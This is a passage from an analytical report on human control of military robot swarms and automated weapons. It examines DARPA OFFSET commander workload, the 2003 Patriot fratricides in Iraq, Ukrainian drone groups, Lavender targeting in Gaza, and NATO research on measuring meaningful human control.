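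If the number of robots were the main cause of overload, its share should rise with the size of the swarm. The counts for six of the shifts give a mixed picture:

| Shift in November 2021 | Commander | Vehicles available | Time in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 | 1 | 80 virtual | 0.9% |
| 11th, 15:00 | 1 | 26 virtual | 9.5% |
| 13th, 14:30 | 1 | 74 real, 20 virtual | 2.2% |
| 18th, 10:00 | 2 | 27 real | 2.3% |
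| 12th, 08:30 | 2 | 55 real, 25 virtual | 3.3% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 2 | 91 real, 30 virtual | 7.7% |

Commander 2 was overloaded more often with larger swarms, but Commander 1 had the most trouble with the smallest one. The shifts also differed in their missions, faults and weather, so the table can't isolate the effect of swarm size. The commanders' activities at the worst moments are more informative.

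### What set off the overload

DARPA had invited distinguished visitors for 16 November, and the team wanted to get every vehicle moving at once. Commander 2 rated their stress at the maximum shortly before the start. During the 35 minutes the visitors watched, 16% of the workload estimates were in overload, compared with 5% afterwards.

The highest estimate of the day came seven minutes in, when Commander 2 was trying to work out which drones were still stuck above the launch area, and whether those flying back had finished their jobs or had "died" in the simulated battle. The longest overload of the shift lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds and came after most of the visitors had left. The commander was again trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. Both events came from a lack of situation awareness, because the commander no longer knew the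 results of the orders already given.

The next day provides an even clearer comparison, because it involves the same person on the same shift. Commander 2 had the longest overload of the exercise, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, while struggling to give orders to 30 virtual robots. The radio network had failed, and no real robots were out. Half an hour later, with the software working, the same commander had more than 100 virtual robots busy and stayed mostly within the normal range.

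Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles added to their workload. Commander 1 felt "red lined" when the automatic selection could not be trusted. The automatic selection treated real and virtual drones alike, and once the commander had to sort carefully through the icons in a crowded launch area to pick only virtual ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. This was a moral decision by the TNO definition, and one of the few in the exercise that affected real people. A similar situation arose on 13 November, when the software recorded only about two minutes of overload, so a low percentage of time in overload can still include the most important moments.

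The ten-minute ratings were even less likely to catch such moments. On 17 November, the rating due at 12:40 would have coincided with a high estimate, but a distraction prevented it. The commanders also tended to rate their workload lower than the software did. If a system relies on operators to report when they have too much to do, some will probably report it late or not at all.

### Congestion at the launch area

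Some of the commanders' work came from robots getting in each other's way. Most of the drones were less than 40 centimetres across, but their GPS positions could be off by up to five metres, so the team had to leave space between them. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, calculated that the launch area first planned for Fort Campbell could hold 206 vehicles at the minimum safe distances, 34 fewer than the team then hoped to bring. A long stretch of road considered earlier would have held only 130.

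A drone that could not find a clear route hovered and kept trying, which used up its battery. On 16 November, 31 such blockages began in the first minute. Most blockages that day cleared within 30 seconds and very few lasted longer than a minute, but each one made the commander wonder what another drone was doing.

The commanders could intervene in real time to nudge a stuck drone upwards, stop it or call it back. Usually they waited for the drones to recover on their own, which is broadly in line with the research on neglect benevolence. Commander 2 intervened early because the visitors were watching, and this contributed to the overload in the first five minutes. A general who wants to see results could prompt the same early intervention in a real operation.

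In simulations with 60 drones, Brown and Adams found that wider spacing, up to about four metres, reduced the total time that drones spent stuck. Launching in two or three waves could also help, but with too many waves, drones taking off ran into others coming home. The number of blockages was a misleading measure of congestion because it could fall when congestion got worse, as a few drones stayed stuck for a long time and never got far enough to meet new obstacles.

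Congestion of this kind is a modest example of emergent behaviour, because each drone followed a sensible rule and nobody ordered them to block each other. The congestion also violates the basic fan-out formula's assumption that one robot's performance does not depend on another's. Simulation predicted much of it, including when blockages would occur, which suggests that planners can foresee some group effects if they know what to look for. But the simulation did not include an enemy. At one heavily defended building, it predicted many blockages that never happened, because the real drones were knocked out before they could queue.

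### Lost links and falling drones

CCAST's robots communicated through a central base station and needed a clear line of sight to it. They often lost contact behind buildings and always lost it inside them. On 17 November, the network failed repeatedly for an hour and a half, and every network restart required restarting all the vehicles. At other times, the robots' reported positions lagged by half a minute or more. The team, which Commander 1 later described as "flying blind", knew the display was wrong but kept giving orders.

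That same afternoon, in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, stronger than the team had ever flown in, one model of drone began dropping out of the sky almost as soon as the mission started. Colleagues urged Commander 2 to call back the remaining ones, but the interface had lost its link and was not receiving data from the vehicles. The commander could not issue the order until someone fixed the connection several minutes later. The team mainly attributed the failures to the wind tilting the drones further than their settings allowed. Because the drones were all the same model, they shared this weakness and needed human intervention at the same time.

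RISE used no central base station. Its robots relayed messages to one another, so the loss of one radio did not cut off the rest. Getting this to work took several attempts, because ordinary Wi-Fi left dead zones between the concrete buildings and the standard messaging software failed beyond a few tens of robots, when too many radios were transmitting at once. Taranta and colleagues had to write their own messaging software. They also kept a separate emergency channel on which the operator could make all the drones land and switch off their motors. This command works for any number of drones and does not depend on the main network, but it stops every drone, including any that are helping someone, and landing is not safe everywhere.

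More connections can also keep a swarm going when its operator wants it to stop. At an earlier exercise, the company Heron Systems added software that let RISE's robots take on jobs while they were in contact only with each other. This makes a mission more robust against lost links, but a robot may also begin a new job when the operator can neither see it nor call it off directly.

Linking the two teams' swarms also had a drawback. In the final days, both teams operated in the town at once, each in its own half, and shared the positions of their vehicles. The commanders largely ignored the other team's robots, but the additional data slowed CCAST's interface, according to Commander 1. The link therefore reduced the commander's control over the robots, even though there were no more of them to control than before.

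### Two commanders, one swarm

On the last afternoon, CCAST's commanders ran the swarm together for the first time. They had 140 real vehicles in the launch area, later added 50 virtual ones, and deployed 110 in all. Commander 1 took the west of their sector and Commander 2 took the east. They could talk across the room, but neither could see the other's orders until they were sent.

Commander 1 never reached overload and said sharing had reduced the work, because they trusted their colleague to handle the other side. Commander 2, who also ran the mission plan, felt the work had increased. There was more talking, and when something happened near the boundary, Commander 2 had to work out which commander had caused it. The researchers had sensor data only for Commander 1, who found the work easier.

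The system was not designed for two commanders, and its log did not record which of them had issued each order. In an exercise this inconveniences researchers, but after a civilian's death investigators would be unable to trace the order to a person. Adding a name to each log entry would be easy, but it is harder to ensure that two commanders know what they are jointly doing. Towards the end of the shift, both were sending robots into the eastern part and had to coordinate by voice. One afternoon with two colleagues who had worked together for four years is very little evidence about how 30 soldiers would share 100 robots.

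### The Pentagon's orchestrator

The Pentagon has since returned to the idea of one operator for many vehicles, this time with software intended for regular use. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". The software is meant to turn a commander's spoken, written or touch instructions into orders for vehicles of different makes, at sea, on land or in the air. Companies face a series of increasingly difficult tests and drop out if they fail one.

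Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Pentagon group behind the challenge, wanted people to give orders in plain language instead of clicking through menus. He called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. He also wanted to act faster and overwhelm adversaries, which can leave the human less time to understand the system.

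On 19 November 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). An officer involved said that the software puts the operator at the centre and reduces workload, but the department will not publish the results of the challenge until it ends. So far, the reduction in workload is a claim by the programme's own staff, whereas Adams and colleagues published their commanders' workload shift by shift, including the bad shifts.

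OFFSET gives some reason to expect that plain language would help. An order such as "search the eastern houses with virtual drones only" would have saved Commander 1 from sorting icons, if the software had understood it correctly. But several of the worst peaks came when a commander was trying to learn what the robots had done. An orchestrator would have to be as good at answering questions as at taking orders, and it could not report on robots that had lost their link.

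### Printed people

DARPA used printed tags, similar to the square codes on parcels, to represent the people and objects in its mock town. The 1,901 tags at Fort Campbell stood for hostile fighters, civilians, bombs, medics and clues. A robot that recognised a tag looked up its number in a list. In RISE, a robot could tell from a distance only that a tag represented a person, and had to come closer to read whether that person was hostile, friendly or harmless. The robots' own software handled most of this.

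This let the teams concentrate on running large swarms, but it removed the hardest part of identifying people. The tags marked civilians unambiguously, so the system did not have to classify people who are often ambiguous in reality, such as someone carrying a gas bottle. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with realistic recognition would make more errors and might increase the commander's workload. The commander would also have difficulty checking the system's identifications. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots kept losing contact. In TNO's example of real-time control, an operator notices unexpected civilians in a drone's images. CCAST's commander mostly saw icons, and would have learned of such civilians only if the software had recognised them.

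The enemy was also undemanding in one respect, since it could not set traps or learn from what the swarm did. Its hostile tags could still disable any robot that came within range, and they disabled many. Both sides in Ukraine jam drones, but the tags did not jam the swarm's network, which failed anyway.

The robots "fired" by Bluetooth. A robot with the right simulated payload had to come close enough to a hostile tag, and some targets required several robots at once. The commanders worked hard to get the robots into position, but nobody had to judge whether a person was a lawful target or whether an attack would harm nearby civilians.

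The commanders would have had to make such judgements in the time available. At one point on 16 November, Commander 2 issued 14 tactics in about a minute. If these had been attacks, each would have involved a human act, as Article 36 demands, but the commander would have had an average of just over four seconds to think about each one.

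## Experience with networked weapons and drones in war

DARPA's swarms fired Bluetooth signals at printed tags, so a commander who lost track of them endangered at most the safety crew. In war, the weapons are real and people can be killed, but wars aren't controlled experiments, and the armies involved keep much of the record secret. The most fully investigated case is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

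### Two aircraft over Iraq

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In semi-automatic mode, a battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system since the 1970s. He thinks its main flaw is that automatic mode is all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence it.

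The Patriot did well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. But over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights past about 60 Patriot units. The board pointed out that this created millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen.

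Two friendly aircraft lost in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,500, but American batteries fired on only 11 targets, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. When nearly everything a system detects is friendly, it can identify nearly all of it correctly and still be wrong in many of the cases in which it fires. The same would apply to 100 armed robots in a town full of civilians.

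The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The battery queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no reply. The crew fired and killed both airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's inquiry found. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, which the cockpit display may not have shown. The Patriot's software used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, based on types from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach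 their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this poor link might have contributed to the crew's failure to load the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The crew had about a minute to decide while watching up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal. The inquiry thought that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the crew had too little information, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, so they had little reason to think that waiting would help.

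After this, some commanders wanted another check before their batteries fired. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone readied a launcher. They meant this to strengthen human control, but it contributed to the next accident.

On 2 April, US missiles shot down an F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy, as he flew back to his ship. Two batteries had mistaken his jet for a ballistic missile. The first, near Karbala, reported a missile to the command centre, which entered it as a missile track. Seconds later, the second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was heading towards the battery. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that the matching reports had made everyone "increasingly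 confident". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

Hawley gives a different account of the last step, in which the officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley also attributes the missile track to radar interference rather than to the jet. He thinks the Patriot missile flew towards a target that did not exist, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

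In Central Command's account, people decided to fire based on wrong information, while Hawley's account is that nobody decided to fire. By Hawley's account, an officer gave an order that was not meant as a command to fire, but the machine fired because of how it was set.

### Faults in one battery and faults between units

| Origin of the fault | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft | IFF failed without the crew knowing | None reported |
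| A single battery | Missile criteria too broad; crew trained to trust the system | False missile track; automatic mode |
| A missing or poor connection | Weak link to headquarters; IFF codes not loaded; flight routes that ignored the Patriots' positions | Officer unaware of the batteries' mode, or forgot it |
| A working connection | None reported | Units took one another's reports as confirmation |

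The Tornado might have survived if the Patriot battery that shot it down had been better connected to other systems. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and that the American military shared far less data between systems than people assumed. It recommended better links and more control by operators.

In the F/A-18 case, the links worked and spread the error. If two batteries each mistake a passing aircraft for a missile once in 1,000 times, and their errors are independent, both will make the mistake together only once in a million times. Their agreement is then strong evidence of a real missile. But if the same interference or software fault causes both errors, the batteries may wrongly agree almost once in 1,000 times, and the second report adds very little evidence. Operators see two reports in both cases, so unless someone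 checks where the reports come from, a larger network can give them more confirmations without more evidence.

Units can also endanger each other when they are not exchanging data. Two days after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted him. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, but it belonged to a Patriot battery, according to a report reposted by the AI Incident Database. A television reporter with the battery said its operators were already struggling with false targets. The pilot had a rule for defending himself against radars, and the Tornado's attackers had one for defending themselves against missiles. Neither rule was unreasonable by itself, but both led to attacks on friendly forces.

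Many of the causes of the accidents predated the war. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley writes that operational tests had already shown that the system tended to misclassify aircraft, but that crews' training did not reflect the results. Crews practised set routines and learned to trust the system "without question". The army also put inexperienced people in key positions. An officer investigating the accidents told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

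This makes tracing difficult, even though people made every decision. The people who wrote the software's criteria were not in Iraq, and the crews did not know how unreliable the criteria were. Hawley reports that an army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, and the recommendation comes close to making the officer a moral crumple zone. Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the officer's superiors may have rejected the recommendation.

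As a first remedy, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for that, so the order largely took the Patriot out of the war, but Iraq fired no more missiles at it. Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. Another of Hawley's accounts, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), describes this as a step back from full automation that avoids the disadvantages of putting launchers on standby.

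However, no setting suits every situation. Both Hawley and the Defense Science Board accept that a mass missile attack requires a high degree of automation. In Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, and crews needed time to tell them apart. In a future war, crews might face a mass missile attack while many friendly aircraft are in the air. Hawley also doubts that a human supervisor is a dependable safeguard. He writes that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, and that officials have accepted "a warm body" at the controls as proof of human control. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests after the war when events departed from the script.

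### What investigators could establish

The Patriot cases are unusual because several organisations investigated them and published at least a summary. The RAF inquiry had the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage, and statements from both sides, but the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to determine exact causes. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. The American boards' reports are also classified, and Hawley could quote only phrases from them.

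The published accounts also differ in emphasis. Central Command blamed the Tornado's loss on its failed IFF and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and how its crew used it. Publication was also slow. Central Command took 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18. Britain's delay was partly because American technical data was hard to get in a compatible format, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*.

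### How many drones a Ukrainian crew directs

Nothing comparable exists for Ukraine, where most of the information comes from the defence ministry, soldiers and companies that sell drone software. The number of drones has clearly grown. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's monthly use at about 10,000 in 2024 and more than 200,000 in 2025. But the number of drones per operator has grown much less.

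RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes current technology in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* as a single operator controlling several platforms, and finds that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that Ukraine already uses swarm systems. Alex Fink is also the name of the American chief executive of Swarmer, the best-known company in the field. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a swarm. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes calling any large Russian attack with Shahed drones a swarm. Hundreds of drones flying to separate targets are not a swarm unless they coordinate.

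The clearest figures are for small groups:

| Use | Drones in a group | People directing them | Human part in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo flights, November 2026 | Not published | One operator | Takes manual control for the last few minutes |
| Heavy bombers of Lasar's Group, August 2026 | Up to 5 | One pilot | Lines up each strike |
| Swarmer's software, about 2025 | Usually 3, up to 8; 25 in tests | Planner, operator and navigator | Selects the target, or also carries out the strike by hand |

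*Multi-drone control* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a system for controlling groups of cargo drones. An operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. They take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click. The ministry reports that one of the first battalions to make regular use of the system doubled its deliveries within a month, but it does not give the number of deliveries or how many drones and crews the battalion had before and after.

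Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber unit, had a different reason to group its drones. Its targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres away, so a pilot used to spend more than 25 minutes flying each way with little to decide. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes software that flies the routes, so the pilot needs to connect for only a few minutes at each strike.

If a strike takes five minutes and a bomber flies by itself for 50, the basic fan-out formula allows 50 / 5 + 1 = 11 bombers per pilot. Five bombers are therefore well within this limit, provided they arrive at intervals. If all five arrive together, the last has to wait 20 minutes near the enemy while the pilot handles the other four. He could shorten its wait by spending less time on each strike, but he would then have less time to notice that someone in the target area is wounded or surrendering.

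Swarmer's software also reduces the number of people a mission needs. An officer told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that his unit usually flew three drones with it, often one for reconnaissance and two to attack a Russian trench. A mission needed three people, compared with nine before, which is still one person per drone. If the same crew flew eight drones, the largest group reported in combat, the ratio would be about 2.7 drones per person. DARPA's contractors reached about 13 vehicles per person in their own exercise, where much of the crew also did physical work. Soldiers in combat have so far used far fewer drones per person, at least in public reports.

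Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, said in Defense One (2025) that his software had been used in more than 70,000 operations. This suggests that small groups of drones are routine for some units, but nobody outside the company has published a count, and an "operation" could be anything from a reconnaissance flight to a coordinated attack. Officials quoted in *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality* (Agence France-Presse, in Kyiv Post, 2026) were more cautious. The head of the defence ministry's AI centre said that swarms were "in the testing phase", and the armed forces' deputy commander-in-chief expected mass deployment in the coming years.

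### Who approves a strike

Fink told Agence France-Presse that Swarmer's drones can either fly themselves to an area where human pilots take over and attack manually, or autonomously strike targets that operators have selected. In both cases, he said, a person decides what is a valid target.

These arrangements give people different amounts of control. A pilot who takes over has real-time control, while an operator who selects a trench in advance has only prior control, and that decision may be out of date by the time the drones attack. That risk depends on the length of the delay, which Swarmer has not published.

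The software also controls more than flight. According to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, a reconnaissance drone maps the routes, and the bombers then coordinate the timing of their attacks with each other. This timing can affect who dies, though engineers may regard it as a technical matter. Suppose the first bomb wounds everyone in the trench and medics reach them before the second bomber arrives. The operator has to notice the change and be able to call off the second attack, and a single approval at the start does not guarantee that the operator can do either.

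None of the public accounts includes how often operators refuse a target the software has found, how long they take to decide, or how many attacks hit civilians or friendly troops. Swarmer's assurance that humans approve strikes may well be accurate, but it does not show how good their decisions are. The company also aims to move away from human pilots in the long term. Its interview with Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, appeared under the heading "Our Goal Is to Replace All UAV Operators". Human commanders could still choose the targets if every pilot were replaced, but fewer people would watch what happens after they approve a strike.

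Russia may have gone further. An April 2026 report by Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS, quoted by Agence France-Presse, concluded that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". This is hard to confirm from the outside, because a drone that selected its own target can look much the same as one whose operator selected the target before the link failed, and neither army has a reason to help outsiders tell the difference.

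### Jamming and the last few minutes

Jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone, which makes real-time control impossible. It can also block the GPS signals the drone uses to navigate. The pilot can then still control the drone, but must navigate by the camera or leave navigation to software.

Ukrainian units have found two ways around jamming, with opposite effects on human control. One is to replace the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable that the drone unrolls behind it. There is no radio signal to jam, so the pilot keeps a live picture and full control until the end of the flight. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The pilot controls one drone at a time in real time. A pilot could in principle switch between several drones, but their cables might tangle if they cross paths,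 and each drone would still need as much attention.

The other way is to make the drone less dependent on its pilot, as the cargo and bomber systems do. One person can then direct several drones, but most of the flight is under prior control. The ministry's description of its grouped drones as "invulnerable" to electronic warfare seems too strong, because even if they do not need GPS, the operator still needs a working connection for the last few minutes. Those minutes can be the most important for human control, and in an attack they are when a drone is likely to be closest to enemy jammers.

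Links between drones can help, as they did in DARPA's exercises, but they also add traffic. SAN reports that Swarmer's early missions overloaded their networks. An army that responds to jamming by connecting more drones therefore has to limit what the drones send, and the operator's video is one of the first things it might cut because video uses so much capacity.

The National Guard's figure shows that an army with enough pilots can use a great many drones without making them more autonomous, because it can keep one person in control of each. Ukraine wants to group drones largely because it is short of people. The deputy commander-in-chief said that the main purpose was to save soldiers' lives, which is a moral reason to accept less direct control.

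### High-volume targeting in Gaza

Israel's use of software to select targets in Gaza shows a similar problem without robots. In this network of people and databases, software proposes targets, intelligence officers review them, and other people approve and carry out the attacks.

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *'Lavender'*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, that software called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said the army had checked a sample of the results by hand early in the war, found about 90% of them correct, and then approved the system for wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, and handled dozens a day. According to the sources, the main check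 was whether the target was a man.

One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 9,250 hours, or more than four years full-time. Fifty reviewers could finish these longer reviews in just over a month, so the short reviews were a choice about staff and speed rather than a technical necessity. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list would have included about 3,700 people the software had misidentified. This is not an estimate of deaths, because not everyone on the list was attacked.

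The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said its rules required an analyst to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

The two accounts conflict on what Lavender does. Both could be partly true about the reviews, because a rule can require an independent examination while officers spend 20 seconds on it. Records of how long each review took, what the officer looked at and how often officers refused approval would help settle this, but the military has not published them. Abraham's sources had first-hand experience, but six people cannot establish what was typical of an army, and outsiders cannot question them.

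The reports also differ from the laboratory evidence. In *Black Box Warfare*, Israeli personnel distrusted a simulated targeting system, especially when a strike would harm many civilians, whereas Abraham's sources described routine approval. Officers in a study judge a few cases without a superior waiting for results, but a unit in a war may have a long list to get through. An individual's scepticism may have little effect if the organisation allows no time to act on it.

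Meaningful human control ensures that people make the moral decisions, but they can still make bad ones, so better reviews would not have settled the whole moral question either. Abraham reported that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. If so, people had set that limit, and software that kept to it was under human control by most definitions.

### Pressures that exercises leave out

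Exercises usually last days or weeks, and participants know that something will happen. But in Iraq, about 60 Patriot units faced a total of nine real missiles in 30 days, so a typical crew spent most of the campaign watching friendly traffic. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley regards sustained vigilance as hard, stressful mental work that nobody should expect operators to keep up for long. None of the wartime accounts includes measurements of fatigue, so how much it contributed to any mistake is unknown.

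A real enemy also adapts. Electronic warfare in Ukraine has pushed whole units towards different drones. This affects people as much as equipment, because a pilot who has learned to watch one drone through a cable needs other skills to supervise five that fly by themselves. Tests of the first arrangement therefore provide little evidence about the second.

The figures that organisations publish reflect the pressure for speed. Swarmer publishes counts of operations, and Ukraine's defence ministry publishes counts of deliveries. Both matter to soldiers at the front, but a decline in the quality of decisions would not appear in either count. Without regular incident reporting, a unit that approves targets faster and less carefully will look more productive.

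Rules can change under this pressure too. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an Israeli order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each risked up to 20 civilian lives, far more than was usual in earlier conflicts in Gaza. The military acknowledged its rules had changed but said it had continued to follow the law. According to the newspaper, the military later tightened some of the rules.

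During the war, by contrast, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire. The response may have differed because the Patriot's mistakes killed the coalition's own airmen, whose commanders had the power to stop the crews from firing. The two cases suggest but cannot establish that armies may be slower to correct errors that harm people outside their own ranks.

Success can also weaken human control, though less noticeably. Fink argues that humans should stay in charge of targets because the technology is "definitely not at the point" where people can trust it with such decisions. This argument will weaken as the technology improves. Confidence in the Patriot grew after its apparent successes against Iraqi missiles in 1991. There were anecdotal reports that it had nearly shot down friendly aircraft, but no accident had happened. The army concluded that automatic mode worked, and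 over the following years it reduced both the training and the experience of the crews who were supposed to supervise the system.

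## NATO research on measuring and monitoring human control

An army that counts the missiles it intercepts, but doesn't measure how well its crews supervise the weapon, can weaken human control without noticing, much as the US Army did with the Patriot. Researchers in NATO's Science and Technology Organization have been working out what else armies could specify, test and monitor. Under the organization's Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) panel, they began with an exploratory team (HFM-ET-178) and continued with a workshop (HFM-322), a research task group (HFM-330) and a symposium (HFM-377).

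### Six dimensions of control

The exploratory team divided "meaningful human control" into six dimensions to make it specific enough to design for. Boardman and McNeish describe these dimensions in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. Both work at the British government's defence laboratory, and Boardman was a member of HFM-330. The last column of the table applies the dimensions to the team of 30 soldiers and 100 robots.

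| Dimension | What the person needs | Likely difficulty with 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Access to the courses of action that are really possible | The display offers only the plans that software ranked highest |
| Influence | A way to change what the system does, live or through limits set beforehand | An order reaches the group but not the one robot that matters |
| Time | Long enough to take in information, decide and act | Questions queue |
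| Understanding of the situation | An accurate enough picture to choose well | Nearly all the robots are out of sight |
| Understanding of the system | Knowledge of its state and of where its information comes from | A warning has passed through several robots |
| Prediction | A fair idea of what the system will do in different circumstances | Robots react to one another |

The team treated every dimension as a matter of degree. An operator with a stop button and half a second to press it has influence but hardly any time. Averaging the six dimensions into one score would hide that lack of time. An operator who scores ten out of ten on five dimensions and zero on time controls nothing, but still averages 8.3.

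NATO's HFM-330 group worked for four years and had members from at least seven countries. Its working description of human control requires that people can "make informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", to produce an effect they want or prevent one they don't. Van Diggelen was a member, but the description is less strict than TNO's definition, which leaves no moral decisions to machines. A commander who can redirect a swarm in time has control by NATO's description, even if the robots have already made dozens of moral decisions. A large network can therefore meet this description more easily, but doing so is weaker evidence that people made the moral decisions.

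The group also drafted requirements that a buyer could put in a contract. One requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for trained people to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act. The square brackets are in the draft and mark words that each project has to replace with something measurable, so the buyer decides how much time is enough. Each project also has to devise a test, probably with users in an exercise or a simulator.

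Suppose a project sets the requirement's time at 60 seconds. One soldier with one robot might pass the test easily, but in the queueing example, two people with 100 robots would fail because their backlog grows without limit. For a network, the requirement is of little use unless it also specifies the number of robots, the number of people and the rate at which questions arrive.

Boardman and McNeish acknowledge this gap. They write that control is complicated enough with one user and one system, and that interactions between many AI systems, people and teams will probably lead to unanticipated emergent behaviour. People might then control each system but still lose control of the whole. Boardman and McNeish list this problem among those that need further work, and their warning is much the same as the one in the TNO chapter.

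### NATO's principles and operations in five domains

NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 adopted six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability, the closest to human control, means that people can detect unintended consequences and can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles include no numerical measures, but they imply some technical requirements. People need a log to trace a decision, and they can disengage a robot that is out of contact only if it already carries instructions for that case.

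Applying the principles is harder when an operation combines land, sea, air, space and cyber forces. NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, which summarises the HFM-377 symposium of 180 participants from 28 countries, identifies two difficulties with such operations: choosing the best available effect and giving different commands a common picture of events. Suppose a cyber unit shuts down a mobile network to stop the enemy from setting off bombs, and the robots in the wrecked block of flats were using that network as their backup link. The commanders' combined actions have cut off the robots, even though each commander has full control of his own system.

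*Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (NATO C2COE, 2026) describes a workshop at NATO's command and control centre of excellence on what staff would need for this kind of work. It emphasises cultural adaptation, knowledge of the systems, trust and training. These all take time to build, but an alliance may have to connect new systems within days. The symposium's participants worried that human factors could become "the first victim of speed (again)". They also called for robust ways to measure meaningful human control, which suggests they did not think they had any yet.

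### The bowtie model

*Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), the final report of NATO STO's HFM-330 group, distinguishes real-time from prior control, and control by one person from control by several. The group concluded that control depends on the whole arrangement of people, technology and organisations, which it drew as a "holistic bowtie", and that control needs attention throughout a system's life.

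Safety engineers in the chemical industry have long used bowtie diagrams, which show a dangerous event at the knot, its causes and the precautions against it on the left, and its consequences and the means of limiting them on the right. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (2024), Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues put a critical situation at the knot and surround it with six levels. Several of these researchers were members of HFM-330.

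1. **The human-machine system.** A person and a machine observe, decide and act, then observe the result. They try to steer towards situations they consider good and away from bad ones. When there are several people and machines, they also need to detect when they are getting in each other's way and agree on who does what.
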